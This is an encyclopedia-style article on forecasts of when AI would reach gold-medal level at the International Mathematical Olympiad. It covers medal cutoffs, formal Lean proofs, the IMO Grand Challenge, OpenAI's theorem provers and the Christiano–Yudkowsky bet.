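# Forecasts of AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad

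## The olympiad, its medals and how forecasts about them are stated

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Since 2019, researchers, forecasting sites and bettors have tried to predict when an artificial intelligence (AI) system would score well enough for a gold medal, and many of them put the chance of this happening by 2025 below ten percent. A Google DeepMind system reached silver level in 2024, several systems reached gold level in July 2025, and in July 2026 several developers reported perfect scores. Judging the forecasts takes some knowledge of the contest, because the score needed for gold changes from year to year and forecasters often meant different things by "gold".

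### The contest

Romania hosted the first IMO in 1959, with seven countries taking part. More than 110 now do, by the IMO's count. Each country sends up to six students, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. On each of two mornings, they have four and a half hours to work alone on three problems. The IMO's *Regulations* allow pens, rulers and compasses but bar books, calculators and computers.

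The six problems come from four areas of school mathematics: algebra (equations, inequalities, functions), combinatorics (counting, arrangements, games), geometry, and number theory (the properties of whole numbers). Contestants must prove a given statement in some problems, and in others must find a number or formula and prove that it is correct.

Each problem earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, and the maximum total is 42. A team's leaders assess their own students' scripts, and the host's coordinators assess them independently. Both follow a marking scheme approved by the Jury, a committee of all the team leaders. The two sides then meet to agree on a score. If they cannot, the dispute goes to the person in charge of that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the Jury.

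Markers give partial credit sparingly. A correct final answer without a proof earns at most 1 of the 7 points, according to Epoch AI (2025), a research institute that tracks AI progress. This matters for AI because much of the training that made language models good at mathematics used problems with short, checkable answers.

Each day's three problems normally go from easiest to hardest, so problems 1 and 4 are easy, 2 and 5 are medium, and 3 and 6 are hard. Most high-school students could not solve even the easy ones.

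### Who gets gold

Under the regulations, at most half the contestants can receive medals, unless two thirds of the Jury vote to exceed that limit, and the ratio of gold to silver to bronze should be about 1:2:3. If half the contestants receive medals, about a sixth of those medals should be gold, which is one for every twelve contestants (8.3 percent). The score needed for gold isn't fixed in advance. The Jury chooses it after the marking is finished, based on how many contestants would fall above and below each possible cutoff.

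Contestants with the same total score get the same medal, so moving the gold cutoff by a point can change the number of golds by several. The Jury has some choice about where to set it. Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, compared the Jury's past decisions with several formulas for dividing the medals. For 2024, three of the formulas would have set a higher cutoff and given 46 golds, while the Jury gave 58. Since 2015 the Jury has voted using charts that show the number of medals but not the underlying scores, which is meant to make it harder for leaders to vote for their own students.

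The cutoffs below come from the IMO's *Results*. The last column shows whether four complete solutions, worth 28 points, would have been enough.

| Year | Gold cutoff | Golds / contestants | Share | Are 28 points enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 26 | 39 / 577 | 6.8% | Yes |
| 2016 | 29 | 44 / 602 | 7.3% | No, 1 short |
| 2017 | 25 | 48 / 615 | 7.8% | Yes |
| 2018 | 31 | 48 / 594 | 8.1% | No |
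| 2019 | 31 | 52 / 621 | 8.4% | No |
| 2020 | 31 | 49 / 616 | 8.0% | No |
| 2021 | 24 | 52 / 619 | 8.4% | Yes |
| 2022 | 34 | 44 / 589 | 7.5% | No |
| 2023 | 32 | 54 / 618 | 8.7% | No |
| 2024 | 29 | 58 / 609 | 9.5% | No, 1 short |
| 2025 | 35 | 72 / 630 | 11.4% | No |

Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of these eleven years. Five (35 points) have been enough every year since 1996, although the 2025 cutoff was exactly 35. The cutoff fell back to 29 in 2026, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), and one British student won gold that year with four complete solutions and 1 point on a fifth problem.

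An AI system of constant ability could reach the gold cutoff one year and miss it the next, partly because the papers vary in difficulty. The cutoff partly corrects for that variation, but it depends only on human scores, and people and AI systems struggle with different problems. Epoch AI called medals a "fickle metric" for AI for this reason. The cutoff is easier for an AI system to reach when a paper is hard for people but routine for the system, and harder to reach when the reverse is true.

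### Rating the problems

People who follow AI and the olympiad often compare exam papers from different years using a scale by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen (2025), in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, rates problems in steps of 5. A problem rated 0 is too easy for the IMO, and one rated 10 would trouble few contestants. The middle of the scale is 25, which suits problem 2 or 5. A problem rated 40 is too hard for those slots, and usually only a handful of students solve one rated 45. Chen calls problems rated 50 "brutal", and fewer than about five contestants may solve one. Ratings of 55 and 60 are for problems that do not belong in a timed exam. From 2000 to 2024, only two IMO problems were rated 50, the last problem of 2007 and the last problem of 2020.

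On this scale, the 2024 problems were rated 5 (algebra), 25 (number theory) and 45 (combinatorics) on the first day, and 10 (geometry), 35 (combinatorics) and 40 (algebra) on the second. The ratings help explain the changes in the gold cutoff shown in the table. In 2021, problems 2 and 3 were both rated 45, and the cutoff fell to 24. In 2022, four of the six problems were rated 20 or less, and the cutoff rose to 34.

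Chen consults contestants' average scores when he rates problems, but he doesn't rely on them alone because they can be misleading. He gives problems 2 and 3 of the 2017 paper the same rating, 40, although contestants averaged 2.304 points out of 7 on problem 2 and 0.042 on problem 3. He says the marking scheme for problem 2 was far too generous, with many students getting 4 or 5 points for work that was nowhere near a solution. Problem 2 also took up the time they needed for problem 3, which offered almost no partial credit.

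The scale is still one person's opinion of what well-trained students find difficult. In *MOHS was a mistake*, Chen, writing as vEnhance (2024), complained that the ratings had set off endless arguments among students, and that students who confidently predicted how many contestants had solved a problem were often far off. The scale also wasn't designed to measure how hard problems are for AI. It is useful mainly for showing that gold medals in different years can reflect performance on problems of quite different difficulty.

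### Formal and natural-language proofs

A contestant at the IMO writes a natural-language proof, meaning ordinary mathematical prose. Here is one for the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even:

> Let a and b be even. Then a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n. So a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is even.

A formal proof makes the same argument in a language that a computer can check. In Lean, the language that matters most in this history, it could look like this:

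```lean
example (a b : Int) (ha : ∃ m : Int, a = 2 * m)
    (hb : ∃ n : Int, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k : Int, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state that if a and b are each twice some integer, then so is a + b. The two "obtain" lines name those integers m and n. The last line gives m + n as the integer for the sum and uses "omega", a built-in procedure, to do the arithmetic. Lean then checks every step and either accepts the whole proof or reports an error.

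A program can check millions of attempts at a formal proof without a person reading any of them, and nobody needs to trust the proof's author, human or machine. But somebody has to translate the olympiad problem into Lean, and a correct proof of a mistranslated problem doesn't count as a solution. Formal proofs also have no natural equivalent of partial credit, such as a score of 3 out of 7.

A system that writes its proofs in prose can take the problem exactly as the students see it, but a person then has to judge whether the argument holds. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) says that automatic checking is not available for such proofs, but that people have well-developed standards for what is valid. Forecasters who wrote questions about AI and the IMO had to decide whether to accept prose proofs, formal proofs or both.

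### Three ways to state a forecast

The simplest forecast is the probability that an event will happen by a given date, such as "8 percent by the end of 2025". On Metaculus, a site that scores forecasts from thousands of people, the community prediction for a yes-or-no question is the median of the users' probabilities, with more weight on recent ones. If five users with equal weight answer 2, 5, 8, 20 and 60 percent, the median is 8, and it would still be 8 if the highest answer were 21.

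A forecaster can also spread probability over future dates. The usual summary gives the median date, with half the probability before it and half after, and two quartiles, with a quarter of the probability before the first and a quarter after the second. On a Metaculus question about when an open-source system would win IMO gold, the prediction of 281 forecasters at one point had a median of July 2026 and quartiles of March 2025 and October 2028.

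Dates of this kind can be converted back into probabilities. Here the probability that the event has happened is 0.25 by March 2025 and 0.5 by July 2026, so by the end of 2025 it must lie between the two, and linear interpolation gives about 0.4. This estimate is rough because the event is tied to a contest in July, so the probability should jump each summer and stay nearly flat in between. A median of July 2026 is especially hard to interpret, since it could mean that the forecasters thought the 2026 contest itself would probably bring the result, or only that they saw about an even chance of the result coming by then.

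The third form is a market price. On the exchange Kalshi, traders could buy a contract that paid $1 if an AI won IMO gold before 2026, and Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* at one point showed a price of 30 cents for "Yes". Suppose a buyer thinks the true probability is p. She gains 70 cents with probability p and loses 30 cents otherwise, so her expected profit in dollars is

0.70p − 0.30(1 − p) = p − 0.30.

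She expects to profit from buying if she believes p is above 30 percent and from selling if she believes it is below, so people read the price as a probability. This reading is only rough, because fees and having money tied up for months also affect what traders will pay, and a wrong price can persist in a market with few traders. The site Manifold works in a similar way with play money.

### Why "AI wins gold" is not yet a forecastable event

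All three forms need resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how a question settles. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a useful test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a genuine clairvoyant, given the question, could say for certain whether the event happened.

A clairvoyant could not say whether "AI wins gold at the IMO" will come true, because the phrase is not precise enough. Read literally, the event is impossible, since only school students can enter and computers are not allowed in the room. Forecasters mean that an AI scores at or above that year's gold cutoff for human contestants. This definition still does not settle whether it would count if, for example, a company announced in 2025 that a secret system had scored 35 points after running for three days, as graded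 by markers the company hired itself.

Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* specified in advance what would count as a win. Only the 2025 problems counted, and the result had to be reported within about a month of the contest, which left little time for published solutions to leak into training data. The system had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the students, and could use any amount of computing power but not the internet. It could give its proofs in formal or natural language.

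Some of these criteria are open to reasonable disagreement. Epoch AI did not think the time limit mattered much, because the interesting question is whether a system can solve the problems at all, and engineers can usually make it faster afterwards. For marking, Manifold required only a report in "reliable publications", whereas the AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund for open mathematical AI, wanted an expert panel to grade human-readable solutions and also required winners to share their models publicly. Kalshi's summary of its rules left the verdict to the prize's sponsor, XTX Markets, and the committee of the IMO Grand Challenge, a 2019 challenge with its own rules, so Kalshi traders were betting partly on what those two bodies would be willing to declare.

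The hardest choice was whether to require that the system exist before anyone knew the problems. One trader commented on the Manifold market that developers could make small changes to a program after seeing the paper. Another added that if they tried many versions, one would probably pass by luck, and no outsider could check. The market's creator conceded much of this but saw no practical remedy. Most leading models are closed, so nobody could verify that one was finished in time. He also wanted rules under which DeepMind's 2024 silver-level result would have counted for silver if it had met the time limit.

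Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal performance* had a stricter publication rule than Manifold's other market: developers had to release the model, or describe it in detail in a paper, before the contest began. A secret model unveiled after the exam with a gold-level score could therefore settle the other market as "Yes" and this one as "No". The stricter market was more lenient on timing, however, because it accepted an equivalent performance after the problems' release. Its price was 12 percent in one snapshot, compared with 38 percent in a snapshot of the other market. The difference in wording can't be assumed to explain the whole gap, because the snapshots are undated and the stricter market had only nine traders, compared with 318 in the other.

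## 2019 to 2021: the IMO Grand Challenge and the first crowd forecasts

The IMO Grand Challenge, a project to build an AI that could win gold at the olympiad, began with a post on a chat forum for users of Lean. Leonardo de Moura, a Microsoft researcher who had launched Lean six years earlier, posted a link to the new project on September 7, 2019 (de Moura, 2019, *IMO Grand Challenge*). Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research was a founder of the challenge, and its committee included Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had won IMO gold in 1987. De Moura jokingly promised "glory, awards, AI legend status, 7 digit salaries" when a forum user asked about a reward.

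### Why the olympiad

Selsam wanted a test that would steer AI research. He told Rute (2021), in *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge*, that he aimed to make the challenge "the ImageNet of the 2020s". ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and competition to classify them drove much of the progress in computer vision in the 2010s.

Olympiad problems are hard but require little knowledge, since the syllabus doesn't even include calculus. In *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* (Quanta Magazine, September 2020), Selsam described them as the hardest kind of problem that smart people "can be taught to solve somewhat reliably". The article's example is problem 5 from 1987, in which contestants had to prove that, for any n of at least 3, there are n points in the plane such that the distance between any two is irrational and any three form a triangle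 with a rational, non-zero area.

One solution puts the points on the parabola y = x², at x = 1, 2, ..., n. The distance between the points at a and b is then

|a − b| √(1 + (a + b)²),

which is irrational because 1 + (a + b)² lies strictly between two consecutive square numbers. The triangle with corners at a, b and c has area |(a − b)(b − c)(c − a)| / 2, which is rational and not zero. Checking all this takes a few lines. The hard part is thinking of the parabola, which the problem does not mention. Buzzard suggested that a computer might find such ideas by generating thousands of them and rejecting the ones that fail.

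### The rules and the reasons for them

The organisers proposed a "formal-to-formal" version of the exam. Under the rules on their page, IMO Grand Challenge, the AI would receive each problem as a statement in Lean and return a proof that Lean could check. They chose this format to remove ambiguity about scoring, since anyone can rerun a Lean check. Joseph Myers, who wasn't on the committee but followed the project closely, later explained in Lacker's forum thread *Current status?* (2020) why prose proofs are difficult to score. The IMO doesn't publish the marking schemes for students' scripts, and markers also rely on a shared sense of what makes a solution complete.

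Lean had to finish checking each proof within ten minutes, which is roughly how long a human judge spends on a student's solution. The organisers gave no separate reason for ruling out partial credit, but the rule fits the format of formal proofs. It made gold harder to reach because the AI could only score multiples of 7, so it would need five complete solutions in a year when the cutoff was 29.

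The AI had the same four and a half hours per session as a human competitor. The organisers set no limit on computing power, so a team could run as many machines as it could afford during those hours.

The last group of rules, on openness, required the system to be open source, public before the first day of the contest and easy for others to reproduce, and barred it from using the internet. Myers explained that if developers finish coding and training before anyone has seen the problems, the system can't have learned from a published solution. He also wanted teams to declare their entry in advance so that they couldn't announce only good results. The original rules did not require this.

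Selsam required reproducibility so that the winning technology would advance science as much as possible. By May 2021 he doubted that the rule would survive. He told Rute that a winning system might depend on a single model that had cost one organisation a billion dollars, and that the committee would then have to adjust the rules. He also expected the committee to agree that a team had met the challenge if it won with prose solutions and no formal step.

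The rules were only a preliminary proposal, and the organisers never settled how to state some of the problems. Many olympiad problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as "how many roots does this equation have?" In a naive translation, the AI must prove that exactly one number n equals the number of roots. It can pass Lean's check by setting n to "the number of roots", without working out that it is, say, 3. In September 2020 one participant in Lacker's thread reported that long discussion had produced no satisfactory answer, and in August 2023 others were still complaining that the committee hadn't decided. Buzzard confirmed that month that the committee had done nothing in years.

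### What machines could prove

Researchers had worked on automated theorem provers since the 1950s. These programs search for a chain of logical steps that ends in the theorem, but the number of possible chains grows very quickly as a program has more known facts to use. Geometry was a partial exception, because a program can often replace the search with algebra. For example, to prove that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle, a program can place the ends of the diameter at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the third point at (x, y), with x² + y² = 1. The two sides that meet at (x, y) are perpendicular if (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0, which simplifies to the given equation x² + y² = 1.

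Harder problems produce systems of polynomial equations that can be too complex for a simple solver, although more efficient techniques existed, such as the "area method" that Buzzard mentioned on the forum. A commenter on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), who had won IMO silver and served on the jury of a harder contest, thought it "extremely likely" that a program could already solve most IMO geometry problems. The commenter considered converting the text into algebra the main difficulty, but gave no test results. Even a perfect geometry solver would earn only 7 or 14 points on most IMO exams, well short of gold.

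The most important advance of the period was GPT-f, OpenAI's language-model prover for Metamath, a formal language simpler than Lean. Polu and Sutskever presented it in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020). They suspected that older provers did worse than people mainly because those provers couldn't invent new mathematical expressions, and that a language model could.

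Their example is a proof that 3 + 2 = 5. In Metamath, the prover works backwards from the goal by applying known theorems, here the rule that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. A is 3 + 2 and C is 5, but the prover has to supply B. If it chooses 4 + 1, it has two smaller goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the second follows at once from Metamath's definition of 5. The original goal doesn't contain 4 + 1, so the prover has to generate it, much as the student has to think of the parabola.

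GPT-f generated 32 suggestions for each goal it processed. A checking program discarded the invalid ones and added the new goals from the rest to a queue. GPT-f next processed the goal reached by the sequence of steps it had rated most probable. In the standard set-up, it processed up to 128 goals per attempt.

A model with about 700 million parameters, trained only on Metamath proofs and some generated exercises, proved 31.58 percent of the theorems in a validation set. Training it first on web text, computer code and mathematical writing raised this to 42.56 percent. Polu and Sutskever then trained the model on its own successful proofs and used its attempts to teach it to predict which goals it could prove. Two rounds of this raised the rate to 47.21 percent. With a longer search and 32 attempts per theorem instead of 4, the final system proved 56.22 percent of a separate test set of about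 1,000 theorems, compared with 21.16 percent for the best previous system. Metamath's maintainers accepted 23 of GPT-f's proofs because they were shorter than the existing ones, apparently the first time a formal mathematics library had adopted proofs from a deep-learning system.

The 56 percent figure is weak evidence of how GPT-f would perform at the olympiad, because the test theorems were a random sample from Metamath's library, where many entries are routine. GPT-f also had trouble with arithmetic. Before Polu and Sutskever added generated exercises to its training, the 700-million-parameter model proved only 12 percent of nine-digit additions, which each take about 48 steps in Metamath. With 100 examples of such proofs in the training data, it proved 76 percent. Polu and Sutskever did produce a formal proof of one IMO problem, from 1972, but a person wrote it with GPT-f's help.

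### How far off success seemed

Buzzard's first reaction was to laugh when the idea of computers solving IMO problems came up at a conference in April 2019. He recalled in a reply to de Moura that he had thought they were "a million miles from this". By September he was less sure. Lean users had formalised several olympiad solutions and found some straightforward, and Selsam had persuaded him that short, ingenious proofs of inequalities might suit machine learning. He still called gold a "very very lofty ambition", but said he wouldn't be surprised if a program solved the occasional problem.

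A year later, the organisers were no more confident. De Moura told Quanta Magazine that if Lean entered the 2020 contest, "we'd probably get a zero." Lean's mathematical library covered most of the first two years of a mathematics degree but lacked some elementary concepts, so some of the problems could not yet even be stated in Lean. Selsam thought that mathematics was harder for a machine than Go, because a Go program is given the rules and needs only to find the best move, while a mathematician must first find the best game to play. None of the three team members quoted by the magazine gave a date or a probability for gold.

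Before the 2021 contest, they aimed to fill the gaps in the library so that Lean could express every type of problem, and to collect formal proofs of dozens of past problems. In May 2021, two months before the contest, Selsam told Rute that they were "still a long way from being able to even state geometry problems". Morrison, another participant in the discussion, suggested a lower bar and promised to be extremely impressed by any system that could convincingly score 1 point out of 42.

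Forecasters therefore had no trend to extend. Selsam recognized that the IMO was too hard to be useful for measuring early progress, because every system would score about zero. He proposed testing on easier olympiads as well.

### The first crowd forecast

Metaculus opened question 6728 on March 8, 2021. The page's title now begins *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), but the original title did not include "open-source", and the web address still omits it. Metaculus had added the word by October 2024, though the exact date is unclear.

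*I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* quotes the core of the question's criteria. The question resolves on the date when an AI system's score on an IMO paper would be high enough for gold. Only the most recent paper counts, which the bettor saw as a protection against training on the answers. The criteria also require the system to be open source, a condition the bettor dropped from his own wager.

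The earliest figures that can still be dated come from November 2021. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, were then discussing the forecast that became their bet on gold by 2025, largely under the Grand Challenge's conditions. Another participant reported that the Metaculus community's median forecast was 2039, with about an 8 percent chance of success by 2025.

If "by 2025" meant the end of that year, four contests remained, and the crowd gave each about a 2-percentage-point probability. It assigned another 42 points to the fourteen contests from 2026 to 2039, or 3 points each. So the forecasters saw gold as a distant event, only slightly more likely in any one year of the 2030s than in 2022.

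It is hard to know how much of this pessimism was about mathematics. The 8 percent was for a system that both reached gold and met the conditions on its release. If forecasters expected half of capable systems to be open source, for example, 8 percent would imply a 16 percent chance of the ability alone. But one participant in the November exchange guessed that most forecasters had overlooked the condition and would have chosen later dates if they had noticed it. If so, 8 percent was closer to their estimate of the ability itself.

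The rest of the forecast's history up to the end of 2023 can't be reconstructed from the available copies of the question page, which date from October 2024 and later. The median at opening in March 2021, the values for 2022 and 2023, and the quartiles around the 2039 median are therefore missing, though Metaculus may still have them in its records. By October 2024, after the first silver-level result, the median was July 2026.

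### Doubts about formal proofs

People close to the challenge recorded their views in 2023, and some had changed their minds about how an AI would win. In January, Selsam wrote in Lacker's thread that formal proof was "now the underdog". He granted that existing language models were nowhere near olympiad level. But he noted that they were essentially larger versions of models that had failed to write coherent sentences a few years earlier, and he saw plenty of room to add computing power and data. He thought the formal route needed a lot of human work that few people had an incentive to do, while prose proofs would improve as a side effect of general progress.

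Mario Carneiro, another participant, replied that this growth had an economic limit. If models kept getting bigger, he argued, only governments could afford them, and nobody would spend that much on a researcher's maths puzzle. Siddhartha Gadgil instead compared large models to power plants, because few companies would build them but many people would use what they produced.

Jason Rute had been 99 percent sure that the first AI solutions to the challenge would be formal, but he lowered that to 80 percent because of Minerva, a Google language model that solved mathematics problems in prose. Johan Commelin drew the opposite lesson from ChatGPT, which he found so good at bluffing that he would trust a computer's proof only if another program had checked it.

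The first informal test on a new paper, at the 2023 IMO, supported the sceptics. One of the markers gave ChatGPT problem 1, the easiest slot of the first day, and according to Myers it produced nonsense and did not even guess the right answer. Rute cautioned that a single naive attempt didn't represent the best existing methods could do, though he doubted that any system would do much better. In late August 2023, Buzzard wrote that the IMO was still too hard for any system. Yutaka Nagashima, who was building a prover in another formal language, Isabelle, hoped to solve one problem at the 2024 contest.

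## 2021 and 2022: Christiano and Yudkowsky put numbers on gold by 2025

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky turned to the olympiad because they needed something to bet on. Christiano had competed at the IMO in 2008 and led research on making language models safe at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center in 2021. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had warned for years that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. Both took the danger seriously, but they disagreed about how suddenly it would arrive.

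### Gradual or abrupt progress

Christiano expected AI to change the world gradually. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. In economic terms, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At the time, it was doubling about every 25 years. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), he still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden jump to overwhelmingly powerful AI.

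Yudkowsky argued in a Discord debate with Christiano on September 14, 2021, that steady technical progress could still have abrupt effects. He pointed out that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not slightly slower aircraft. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly ended the world. Alexander illustrated the idea with an AI whose "effective IQ" triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, but going from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of progress is the same.

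Christiano asked for bets about 2025, but the two men struggled to find any because both expected most existing trends to continue for a few years. Yudkowsky named some events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years or a company spending $10 trillion on training one model, but neither would settle their disagreement soon. They also discussed machine translation, self-driving cars and romantic chatbots, but found no clear difference in their probabilities.

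After the transcript appeared in November, Yudkowsky and Christiano continued the argument in the comments, where Yudkowsky asked what theorem provers should not be able to do within five years. He suspected that the field lacked one idea, comparable to the combination of neural networks and search that had let DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players. If someone found it, provers could improve very quickly. Christiano planned to forecast by drawing fairly straight lines through results like those of OpenAI's GPT-f. An early gold would therefore fit Yudkowsky's view better than Christiano's.

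The IMO question was only loosely connected to the larger argument, however. Christiano said that nobody could forecast the IMO from a trend line so early and so far ahead, so the question tested "different parts" of his thinking. He later added that little money had gone into theorem proving, whereas his case for gradual progress was about crowded, well-funded fields.

### From "out of reach" to 8 percent

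Christiano first answered that the IMO Grand Challenge was "significantly more than 5 years away". His median guess was that in five years, provers would solve 10 percent of the problems on the IMO shortlist, from which the Jury picks the six contest problems. He excluded geometry and three-variable inequalities, which he considered easier for machines.

Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to see a series of shocking headlines in 2023 and then the challenge beaten in 2024. Christiano put the chance of that at about 1 percent, then raised it to perhaps 2 percent after a little more thought. He put the chance of the challenge being beaten by the end of 2025 at less than 4 percent.

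When another participant mentioned Metaculus's crowd forecast of 8 percent, Yudkowsky doubled it and said his own probability was "at least 16%". He then noticed the open-source rule, which he called a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and restated his forecast as a more than 16 percent chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, whether or not anyone released it.

So far, Christiano had relied on his memories of 2008. He thought gold usually took five complete solutions. He then went through the IMO papers from 2011 to 2020 and considered how "a very impressive automated theorem prover" might do on each. The table gives his judgments, along with the number of problems he thought the prover could miss and still reach gold.

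| Paper | Misses allowed | Problems he thought hard for a prover | Gold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2 | None singled out; 3 and 6 looked open to brute force | Seems possible |
| 2012 | 2 | 3 and 6 | Tough but possible |
| 2013 | 1 | 2 and 6 | Probably not |
| 2014 | 1 | 6, and either 2 or 5 | Probably not |
| 2015 | 2 | 6, perhaps 3 | Seems possible |
| 2016 | 1 | 3 and 6, perhaps 2 and 5 | Probably not |
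| 2017 | 2 | 3, perhaps 5 and 6 | Tough but possible |
| 2018 | 1 | 3, perhaps 5 | Tough but possible |
| 2019 | 1 | 3, perhaps 5 | Tough but possible |
| 2020 | 1 | 3 and 6, perhaps 4 or 5 | Unlikely |

He could imagine an AI winning gold on all four papers where a gold medalist could miss two problems, but on only two of the six where they could miss one. Gold looked much easier than he had expected, and he wrote that he felt bad about his 4 percent forecast. Developers could also try every year until they got an easy paper.

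In his final forecast, he gave a 4 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would solve the hardest problem in at least one of the four IMOs from 2022 to 2025, and an 8 percent chance that one would win gold. To avoid later disputes, he defined the hardest problem as problem 6 in most cases. He would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

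He considered lower medals much more likely and later put "bronze or silver" at maybe 20 percent, though he said he had hardly thought about that number. He also guessed that an AI that reached gold would have only about a 20 percent chance of solving all six problems. Combined with his 8 percent for gold, this implies about a 1.6 percent chance of a perfect score by 2025.

Christiano later described his first reaction as a snap judgment that gold by 2025 was "totally out of reach", and called it a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are. He thought the error was weak evidence about AI forecasting, since he had revised the judgment within the same week without seeing any progress in AI. This seems only partly right, because anyone forecasting an AI's performance on a test needs to know what the test requires, and the gold cutoffs were public all along.

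Yudkowsky also objected more generally to confident pessimism. He argued that sceptics who say something won't happen in the next five or ten years are usually right, because it can first happen in only one year, but that many of them will say the same thing until two years before it happens. He called the ability to rule things out "Nope Vision" and thought it rarely extended beyond about two years. Christiano answered that how far ahead people can rule things out depends on how long and steady the trend is. He considered four years a fairly short horizon for his own pessimism, because a laboratory could still increase the computing power spent on theorem proving by several orders of magnitude.

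### OpenAI's olympiad prover

The forecasts were in a long comment thread when OpenAI announced a new prover on February 2, 2022. Christiano wrote *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* "in honor of" the announcement, to state both predictions publicly and give each man a last chance to change his.

In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), Polu, Han and colleagues described the prover, a version of GPT-f for Lean with 774 million parameters. They wanted it to learn from practice, as Go programs do, but a Go program can play against itself and so always has an opponent of its own strength. A prover given a theorem far beyond its ability finds no proof to learn from. So they collected statements of widely varying difficulty, without proofs. The prover attempted all of them, they retrained it on the proofs it had found, and it tried again. Each round could bring slightly harder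 statements within reach.

They tested this on 5,600 computer-generated inequalities, built by combining well-known ones up to six levels deep. A prover that searched repeatedly without retraining proved none of the 800 deepest, but with retraining between rounds it proved 6.

In *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022), OpenAI prepared its system for olympiad problems by translating 327 exercises into Lean by hand, mostly from textbooks for contest students, and adding them to the training statements. It tested the system on miniF2F, a set of 488 formal contest problems split into a validation half and a test half. The headline result was 41.2 percent on the validation half with eight attempts per problem, compared with 29.3 percent for the best earlier system. On the test half, the improvement was smaller, from 29.2 to 34.5 percent.

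The problems solved included 26 from the AMC 12 and 6 from the AIME, two American contests that are easier than the IMO, and 2 adapted from the IMO itself. One of those two, from 1961, was a much weaker version of the original. The other was problem 2 from 1964. If a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, prove that

a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc.

The right side minus the left side equals

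½[(b + c − a)(b − c)² + (c + a − b)(c − a)² + (a + b − c)(a − b)²].

Any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, so b + c − a and the two similar factors are positive. Squares are never negative, so the whole expression is at least zero. OpenAI's model proved the inequality with one line of Lean that called a built-in procedure, "nlinarith", and gave it the hint that (b − a)², (c − b)² and (c − a)² are not negative. The procedure multiplies known facts together and looks for a combination that proves the inequality.

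One commenter on *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems*, a forum discussion of the result, thought that Lean's built-in procedures had done most of the proving. They would have been much more impressed by a proof of a combinatorics or number theory problem, such as problem 1 or 5 from 2021. Another replied that finding even a short hint is not trivial, because if a proof has about ten symbols and each can be one of 10 to 100, there are between 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰ possibilities.

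Lean users also found a mistake in the announcement. In *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, Bailey, Polu and Carneiro (2022) discussed an example in which the translator had given two formulas for a function f and none for a function g. Polu agreed that this made a fairly challenging problem trivial, and he added a footnote.

Polu and colleagues thought their models' main weakness was that they could not chain together more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning, and they called the models "very far from being competitive with the brightest students". The result is better evidence that provers could improve through practice than that they were close to olympiad gold. Christiano did not change his numbers in response to the result.

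### Which problems suit a machine

The 1964 inequality is an example of what Christiano thought would be easy for machines. He expected a prover to handle most geometry problems and three-variable inequalities "for free". He also thought it could solve many functional equations, which ask for every function that satisfies a given condition, and many Diophantine equations, which ask for solutions in whole numbers. Problems 1 and 4 also seemed within reach to him, because they are often nearly mechanical even for people. He thought the hardest for machines would be difficult combinatorics problems that each need a new idea rather than a standard method.

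If an exam had enough problems that suited machines and the gold cutoff was 28 or lower, a narrow prover could reach gold without being able to solve any original combinatorics problems. Christiano worried about this more than about a general language model becoming good at mathematics.

In a 2025 comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the bet, he estimated that those skills would be enough for gold in 10 to 20 percent of years. If papers vary independently, a prover with exactly those skills that entered four contests would have a chance of at least one gold between

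1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 percent and 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59 percent.

If he had roughly the same estimate in mind in 2022, he must have put the chance at only 8 percent mainly because he doubted that anyone would build such a prover in time.

Readers of his public statement objected mainly to the relation between his two numbers, and they disagreed about which one to change. One would have put the hardest problem *above* gold. The IMO doesn't try to make its problems hard for computers, this reader pointed out, and problem 3 from 2005 has a one-line proof for a program that can write expressions as sums of squares. Christiano accepted much of this. He put the chance of a three-variable inequality in the hardest slot at 2 to 3 percent for each contest, or about 10 percent over four contests, and thought that a serious effort would then solve it half the time. That route alone gives

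0.10 × 0.5 = 5 percent,

which is already more than his 4 percent, although it assumes that someone makes a serious effort. He kept the number anyway. If an AI solved a "hardest problem" of that kind, he said, people could fairly mark him down for it, but he would regard it as something of a technicality.

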